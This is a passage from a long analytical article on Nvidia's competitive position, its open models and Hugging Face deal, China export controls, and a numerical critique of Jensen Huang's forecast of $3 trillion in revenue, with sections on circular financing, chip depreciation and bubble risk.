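Huang's best reply is that the companies that own the chips often don't choose which kind to use. Cloud companies rent much of their computing to thousands of customers, and Google can't move a bank's CUDA programs to TPUs just because it owns both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The AI labs also make up a minority of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supports this point, but it also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their share quickly. Those two can switch most easily, so their growth would weaken the protection CUDA gives Nvidia even if no other customer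 switched.

### Whether Nvidia's share is growing

Huang told Fridman that in AI computing "we're increasing share". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the best public source for checking this claim. It converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 by comparing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's. This measure is rough because real performance also depends on memory, networks and software. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Trainium.

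The table shows Nvidia's share of the chips sold in three quarters of 2024, calculated from the data in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Quarter | Share of computing | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 62% | 77% |
| April–June 2024 | 61% | 78% |
| July–September 2024 | 61% | 80% |

Nvidia's share of spending is higher than its share of computing because it charges more for the same computing. An H100 cost about $25,000, while Google paid its suppliers about $14,000 for TPUs with the same peak speed, not counting its own design costs. Over these months, Nvidia's share of spending rose slightly and its share of computing stayed about the same. In January 2026 Epoch AI still put Nvidia at just over 60 percent of all AI computing, so there was no sign of a large gain before the interview.

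Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The total computing power shipped doubled over the same period, growing faster than the number of chips because the newer ones are more powerful.

Nvidia sold roughly 5,000 Vera Rubin racks, containing 360,000 GPUs, in the quarter to October. Each GPU has nearly nine times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they equal about 3.2 million H100s. If the rest of the quarter's data-centre revenue, about $88 billion, had all come from Blackwell racks at an assumed $3.5 million each, it would add another 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That assumption is generous to Nvidia, since part of that revenue came from networks and CPUs.

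Nvidia therefore sold at most about four times as much computing power as Broadcom shipped in TPUs. Two years earlier, by Epoch AI's figures, it had sold 4.6 times as much as Google's suppliers. The quarters don't match exactly and the prices are uncertain, but Google has probably gained a little on Nvidia. Nvidia could still have gained on AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

Forecasters expect a bigger change. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* predicts that companies will ship more than 15 million custom AI chips in 2028, exceeding the number of data-centre GPUs. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) reports a forecast that Google alone could make about as many chips as Nvidia. But chip counts are a poor guide to computing power. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, and a Rubin GPU is nominally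 as powerful as three or four of them.

Competition hasn't yet forced Nvidia to lower its prices much. Nvidia's results show a gross margin 1.4 percentage points higher in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier. The shortage of chips helps to explain this, so it won't be clear how well CUDA protects Nvidia until customers can get as many chips as they want from any supplier.

### Why Nvidia gives models away

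Nvidia also develops AI models and lets anyone download them. For Nemotron 3 Super, it has published the training data and methods too. Huang's first reason was that a company designing computers for AI models has to understand how those models are changing.

Nemotron's design is a good example. In a standard model, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a conversation ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The KV cache also grows with the length of the conversation. Nemotron 3 replaces many of the attention layers with state-space model (SSM) layers, which keep a fixed-size summary and update it after each token. The summary may lose details, such as a phone number from an hour ago, so Nemotron keeps some attention layers to look them up. Huang told Stratechery that this combination makes the model intelligent and efficient.

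If most developers adopted such designs, long conversations would need much less memory, and customers might have less use for the storage rack that Nvidia built for KV caches. Training its own models gives Nvidia a better idea of where designs are heading than reading other companies' papers would.

Huang's other reasons were that industries and countries need open models to build on, and that somebody has to develop models for things other than language, such as weather, proteins and driving. He didn't mention that open models also help Nvidia sell GPUs. A company that downloads an open model needs computers to run it and will probably rent ones with Nvidia chips, whereas the lab behind a closed model chooses the chips itself and may prefer TPUs.

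In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open models. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The price of $12,930,300,000 appears to be a joke, because 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard list of characters.

Buying Hugging Face would strengthen Nvidia's position with developers more than any single model could. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to all models, clouds and chips, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. Competitors still have reason to worry, because Hugging Face's software helps developers run models on AMD, Google and Amazon chips, and Nvidia could slow that work by assigning fewer engineers to it. Regulators raised a similar concern when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, whose designs many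 of Nvidia's rivals use, and Nvidia gave up that purchase in 2022.

### China

Huang called China "the fastest innovating country in the world today". He told Fridman that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that most of them are still in China. He attributed the country's pace of innovation to good schools, cities that compete to build their own car and AI companies, and engineers who share what they know with old classmates at other firms. He said that companies might as well publish their work because secrets get out anyway, and that this is why China contributes so much open-source software.

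The figure of one half is reasonable, but many of the best researchers have left China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth, 47 percent had earned their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, compared with 42 percent in the United States. These shares may have changed since.

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business because of export controls. In October 2022 the US government banned sales of its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions with slower links between chips, and a year later the government banned those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's 8-bit speed but slightly faster memory. That made it weak for training but quite good at generating tokens, where memory speed matters most.

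The government restricted the H20 too in April 2025. It relented that summer, but by then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy it. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95 percent to zero. President Trump said in December that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In its February 2026 forecast, a month before the interview, Nvidia still assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China.

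Huang has long argued that the controls help Huawei, and his theory of installed bases explains why. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, which makes Huawei's platform more useful to later customers. Epoch AI's table suggests that this shift began early. In the third quarter of 2024, Huawei's AI chips totaled about 45,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the H20s Nvidia sold. In August 2025, Huawei said it would make its alternative to CUDA open source.

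Huang has an interest in making this argument, since he wants to sell chips in China. Supporters of the controls reply that the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and that this is worth some lost sales and a stronger Huawei. China's government also wants its companies to use Chinese chips regardless of US policy, as it showed when it discouraged them from buying the H20. More sales might have kept Chinese developers on CUDA for a few more years, but probably not permanently.

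## The forecast of $3 trillion in revenue

When Fridman asked whether Nvidia might one day be worth $10 trillion, Huang said the company could have $3 trillion in revenue "in the near future" because he saw no physical limit to prevent it, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. He also said he was "absolutely certain" that the share of world output spent on computation would be 100 times higher than in the past. Huang said Nvidia is "not in the market share business". Most of the market he expects doesn't exist yet, he said, so Nvidia has nobody to take share from and investors struggle to picture how big the company could become.

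### Revenue and market value

Fridman asked about market value and Huang answered mostly about revenue, but the two can move in opposite directions. Revenue is what customers pay a company in a year. Market value is the total price of its shares, which depends on the profits investors expect.

Nvidia, for example, lost about a quarter of its market value over the last year while its profit doubled. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company became the first to pass $5 trillion in market value in 2025 and was worth $3.7 trillion on 18 November 2026. Over roughly the same period, its quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion and its net profit from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion.

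Investors often compare companies by dividing market value by yearly profit. Nvidia's ratio, calculated with four times the latest quarter's profit, fell from about 39 to 14. At a ratio of 39, its present profits would make it worth $10 trillion. At 14, it would need a yearly profit of about $710 billion to reach that value. Nvidia now keeps 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as net profit, so it would need revenue of about $1.25 trillion.

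A value of $10 trillion is therefore a much more modest forecast than $3 trillion in revenue. With the same profit margin and a ratio of 14, a company with $3 trillion in revenue would be worth about $24 trillion.

### A hundred times computing's share of world output

Huang didn't say what share of world output he was starting from. If it was more than 1 percent, a hundredfold increase would take it past 100 percent, so the claim depends on what he counts as computation.

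World output was about $101 trillion in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and is now around $120 trillion. The table shows four possible meanings. The first and third rows use estimates from the research firm Gartner, and the second uses Huang's figure of $1 trillion for the annual budgets of IT departments.

| What "computation" might mean | Yearly spending | Share of output | 100 times that share |
|---|---|---|---|
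| All information technology, including phones and telecoms, 2022 | $4.4 trillion | 4.4% | 440% |
| IT departments' budgets | $1 trillion | about 0.9% | about 90% |
| Data-centre equipment, 2022 | a little over $200 billion | 0.2% | 20% |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, year to January 2023 | $15 billion | 0.015% | 1.5% |

The first meaning is impossible, and the second would leave a tenth of output for food, housing and everything else. The third is the most natural reading, since Huang was contrasting data centres that store files with data centres that generate tokens. Twenty percent of output is about twice what the world spends on health care and most of what it invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories. An economy could in principle operate this way if machines did most of the work, but nothing in the interview justifies being "absolutely certain" of it.

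The fourth meaning is much easier to believe. Nvidia's data-centre sales are now running at about $430 billion a year, or 0.36 percent of world output, which is already 24 times the share in the table. Another fourfold increase would complete the hundredfold rise and bring the share to about 1.5 percent. But 1.5 percent of today's world output is $1.8 trillion, well short of $3 trillion.

Huang was also certain that the world economy will grow faster, but this would help his forecast only modestly. Revenue of $3 trillion would be 2.5 percent of today's world output. After five years of 5 percent annual growth, including inflation, it would be 2.0 percent of output. With 10 percent annual growth, it would be 1.6 percent.

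### How many years it would take

Nvidia's revenue has grown very fast. The January 2026 figure comes from NVIDIA (2026), and the April figure is an estimate based on the growth Nvidia reported for the following quarter.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | 73% |
| April 2026 | about $82 billion | about 85% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% |
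| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 91% |

The forecast looks a little better than it is because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Without the extra week it would be about $121 billion, only 4 percent more than the previous quarter. However, Nvidia beat its $108 billion forecast for the October quarter by 7 percent. The forecast also assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

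The financial year ending in January 2027 should bring in about $424 billion. Growth of 75 percent would take the next year's revenue to about $740 billion. Until August, analysts had expected only about $570 billion for that year, Gerut reports. The time from there to $3 trillion depends on the yearly growth rate, g:

years = ln(3,000 / 740) / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth after January 2028 | Years needed | First financial year above $3 trillion ends in |
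|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.5 | January 2031 |
| 50% | 3.5 | January 2032 |
| 30% | 5.3 | January 2034 |
| 20% | 7.7 | January 2036 |
| 10% | 14.7 | January 2043 |

Huang's forecast is less far-fetched than it sounded in March. Nvidia's revenue has roughly doubled every year for four years, starting from $27 billion, and would need to double only twice more after January 2028 to reach $3 trillion. But each doubling requires far more new sales than the last. In the top row, Nvidia would have to add $1.7 trillion in sales in the final year alone. Amazon and Walmart, the two companies with the highest sales, had combined sales of about $1.4 trillion in their last full financial years.

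Nvidia's own market forecast suggests revenue below $3 trillion. In November 2025 the company expected the whole industry to spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, according to Fortune (2025). Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia receives about 40 percent of capital spending at cloud companies and about 80 percent elsewhere, and that each group provides half of its business, 虎嗅网 reports. These figures give Nvidia about 53 percent of total spending, or $1.6–2.1 trillion a year. At that share, the industry would have to spend $5.6 trillion a year for Nvidia to reach $3 trillion.

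### Possible and likely

To show how wrong such doubts can be, Huang recalled a chief executive who told him that a chip company without its own factories could never pass $1 billion in revenue. Someone else later put Nvidia's limit at $25 billion. Nvidia has far exceeded both figures, but that doesn't make the $3 trillion forecast any more likely to come true.

Huang is right that $3 trillion in annual revenue is physically possible. In the October interview he said a gigawatt of capacity now contains more than $40 billion of Nvidia's products. At $40 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion would pay for 75 gigawatts a year, nearly twice what SemiAnalysis expects the whole industry to add in 2027. Running at 70 percent of full power, the machines sold in one year would use about 460 terawatt-hours annually, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. World electricity generation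 has recently grown by roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, so there would be enough if data centres took nearly half of each year's increase.

The physical limit that matters is how quickly people can build, and Huang named land, power and construction workers as the main bottleneck for 2027. The other limit is whether customers will want $3 trillion of equipment each year and be able to pay for it.

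### What customers would have to earn

A one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion needs to earn about $15 billion a year to repay its investors within five years and cover its running costs. If Nvidia sold equipment for 75 gigawatts every year and each site lasted five years, 375 gigawatts would be in use at any time:

375 × $15 billion ≈ $5.6 trillion a year

AI companies would have to pay this for computing, on top of what they pay their staff. If computing took 70 percent of their revenue, they would need to sell about $8 trillion of services a year. That is about 40 times the $200 billion in revenue that the investor Brad Gerstner expects the leading labs and some other model companies to receive this year.

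Not all of that would have to come from selling tokens. Meta can use GPUs to choose better advertisements, and a carmaker can use them to avoid expensive crash tests. But someone would still have to gain $8 trillion a year in extra sales or lower costs. Huang has said that companies spend roughly $50 trillion a year on equipment and operations, including labour, so AI would have to replace or improve about a sixth of that spending. That could happen if agents become good enough to do a large part of office work, but it is very unlikely within the few years that "near future" suggests.

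### A few large buyers

The sceptics' case starts with Nvidia's current customers. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This was 56 percent of its data-centre revenue. If hyperscalers accounted for the same share of $3 trillion in revenue, they would pay Nvidia nearly $1.7 trillion a year. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2025.

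Nvidia replies that its customer base is broadening. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, and the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69 percent. In August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said other customers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). This is progress, although the hyperscalers' share rose slightly in the quarter after her statement. Some of the smaller clouds also rent their machines to hyperscalers and AI labs, so the final users are less varied than the buyers.

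As further evidence, Kress said venture capitalists had put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70 percent of such money goes on computing. That comes to about $280 billion in six months, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same time was about $164 billion. This evidence is more worrying than she intended, because it means much of the demand for computing rests on investors' money instead of payments from users, and investors can stop much more suddenly.

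### Nvidia's money in its customers

Nvidia also helps to pay for its own sales, which critics call circular financing. Osmonbekov reports that it bought $58.1 billion of other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same months of 2025. It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI lab, which then spends the $10 billion on Nvidia's machines. Nvidia gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 percent, the machines cost it about $2.5 billion, so it has in effect traded $2.5 billion of hardware for shares priced at $10 billion. That is an excellent trade if the lab succeeds, but if it fails, the revenue was partly illusory because no outside customer paid it.

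The share purchases equal about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue over those nine months. Not all of that money comes back as orders, so most of Nvidia's growth must have another source. But Nvidia is also exposed through its guarantees of other companies' obligations, which reached $118 billion. Of that, $105 billion supports a data-centre project in Ohio, which will hold Nvidia machines leased to OpenAI, according to Gerut. Nvidia has also committed $32 billion to neoclouds, smaller companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing. With its commitments to suppliers, the total is $540 billion, or about two years of profit at the latest rate.

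Kress said that in its deals with neoclouds, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which persuades banks to lend for it, and in return takes a share of any rental income above that level. "We're not making loans," she said, and pointed out that Nvidia gets paid twice, for the hardware and from the rent. This holds while the sites are full, but if they empty, Nvidia has to pay for unwanted capacity just when fewer customers are ordering new machines. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that this leaves the company "double exposed".

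Lucent and other makers of telephone equipment lent money to their customers in the late 1990s and lost heavily when many of them went bankrupt. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was and could survive large losses on these deals. Investors still see a risk. After reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio project, the yearly cost of insuring its debt for five years rose from 0.40 to 0.82 percent. In November, Moody's kept Nvidia's very high credit rating but lowered the outlook from positive to stable, EconoTimes reports.

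### How fast chips lose value

Cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic for AI chips. For a site with $35 billion of computers, the annual expense would be $5.8 billion over six years or $11.7 billion over three. A shorter life would make many AI data centres much less profitable than they now appear.

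So far, rental prices contradict the claim that a GPU loses its value in three years. *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026), citing the economist Jason Furman, reports that the price of renting an H100, a 2022 GPU now in its fourth year, has risen more than 50 percent since December 2025.

The rise also reflects the shortage, which won't last forever. SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs $1.84 an hour to own and run a GPU in a GB200 rack and $3.57 for one in a Vera Rubin rack, which makes 2.9 times as many tokens at moderate speeds. If anyone could rent a Rubin GPU at cost, an hour on the older GPU would be worth at most:

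$3.57 / 2.9 = $1.23

The GPU's owner would lose a third of the cost of owning and running it. The GPU would still be worth running, because its electricity costs only about ten cents an hour, but the owner might never recover the purchase price. Burry was wrong about 2026 but could still be right about the first year that supply catches up with demand.

### Large promises and small productivity gains

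Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing of 2 November 2026 that it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. At that rate the commitments equal 13 years of revenue, but if revenue doubled every year, three years' sales would roughly cover them. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. The danger is that growth slows much further while the commitments stay the same.

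Data from the wider economy offer less support for the forecast. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

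These findings aren't conclusive, because companies take time to reorganise their work around a new technology. Economists complained in the 1980s that computers had not raised productivity, and American productivity growth sped up only in the later 1990s. McKinsey's figure also counts companies but doesn't measure how much each one gained. But Nvidia's forecast depends on the gains coming soon. If they take 15 years, many of today's chips will have worn out before earning back their cost.

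### Whether this is a bubble

Thompson doubts that AI in 2026 resembles the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Some internet companies then traded at several hundred times their earnings, while Nvidia traded at less than 13 times in mid-November. More than 95 percent of the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies had laid was unused in the early 2000s, whereas today customers can't buy as many chips as they want. American share prices have also risen only slightly faster than profits since 2019.

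Nvidia's low ratio of share price to profit is limited evidence against a bubble, because investors may simply expect the profit to fall. That profit depends on a shortage and on customers' spending plans, both of which could change. Thompson himself thinks the case for a bubble isn't hard to make, citing rising borrowing costs, signs of slower growth at the AI labs, a possible political backlash after the 2026 elections, and Huang's resignation. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, six days after Thompson's article, but the other three concerns remain.

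### Huang's answer to the sceptics

On the BG2 podcast in October, Gerstner objected that the labs would have to keep doubling their revenue. Huang answered that people were looking at too few customers. He said frontier labs make up only 25 to 30 percent of demand, and that established computing, which makes up about a third, would grow by 30 to 40 percent a year even without the labs. According to 虎嗅网, Nvidia serves five or six frontier labs, and the remaining demand comes from thousands of start-ups and new cloud companies, about 80 percent of which use open models.

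The 虎嗅网 article warns that this is a seller's account of its customers, and that investors should wait for Nvidia to publish the same breakdown in its results. Kress has given a similar figure for the labs, about a quarter of next year's business. If the labs stopped buying, Nvidia's revenue would drop to around its level in the spring of 2026. The company would be in no danger, but the start-ups would probably cut back too, since many of them depend on the same investors.

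Ordinary computing is a good cushion, but it couldn't bring Nvidia's revenue to $3 trillion soon. A third of the present data-centre business is about $143 billion a year. At 35 percent growth, that would reach $640 billion in five years and $3 trillion in a little over ten. Huang also expects a great deal from "physical AI", such as robots, self-driving cars and medical scanners. He said it brought in $10 billion in the first half of 2026, so it might bring in $20 billion this year, twice as much as last year. If it kept doubling every year, it would bring in only $160 billion in 2029.

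Huang had been more cautious in September, when he told Ezra Klein that supply would eventually overtake demand, though not in the next two or three years. 董 reports that he expected growth to resume afterwards because companies in every industry keep investing in ways to use AI.

This fits badly with $3 trillion in the near future. Even at 75 percent growth, Nvidia wouldn't reach $3 trillion in annual revenue until the year ending in January 2031, and Huang's assurance extends only to September 2029 at the latest. A single bad year would delay the goal considerably. If revenue grew by 75 percent to $1.3 trillion in the year ending in January 2029, fell by 30 percent the next year, and then grew by 40 percent a year, Nvidia would pass $3 trillion in the year ending in January 2034.

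Shareholders might wait even longer. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, passed its boom-time revenue within about four years of the crash, but its share price didn't return to its March 2000 peak until December 2025.
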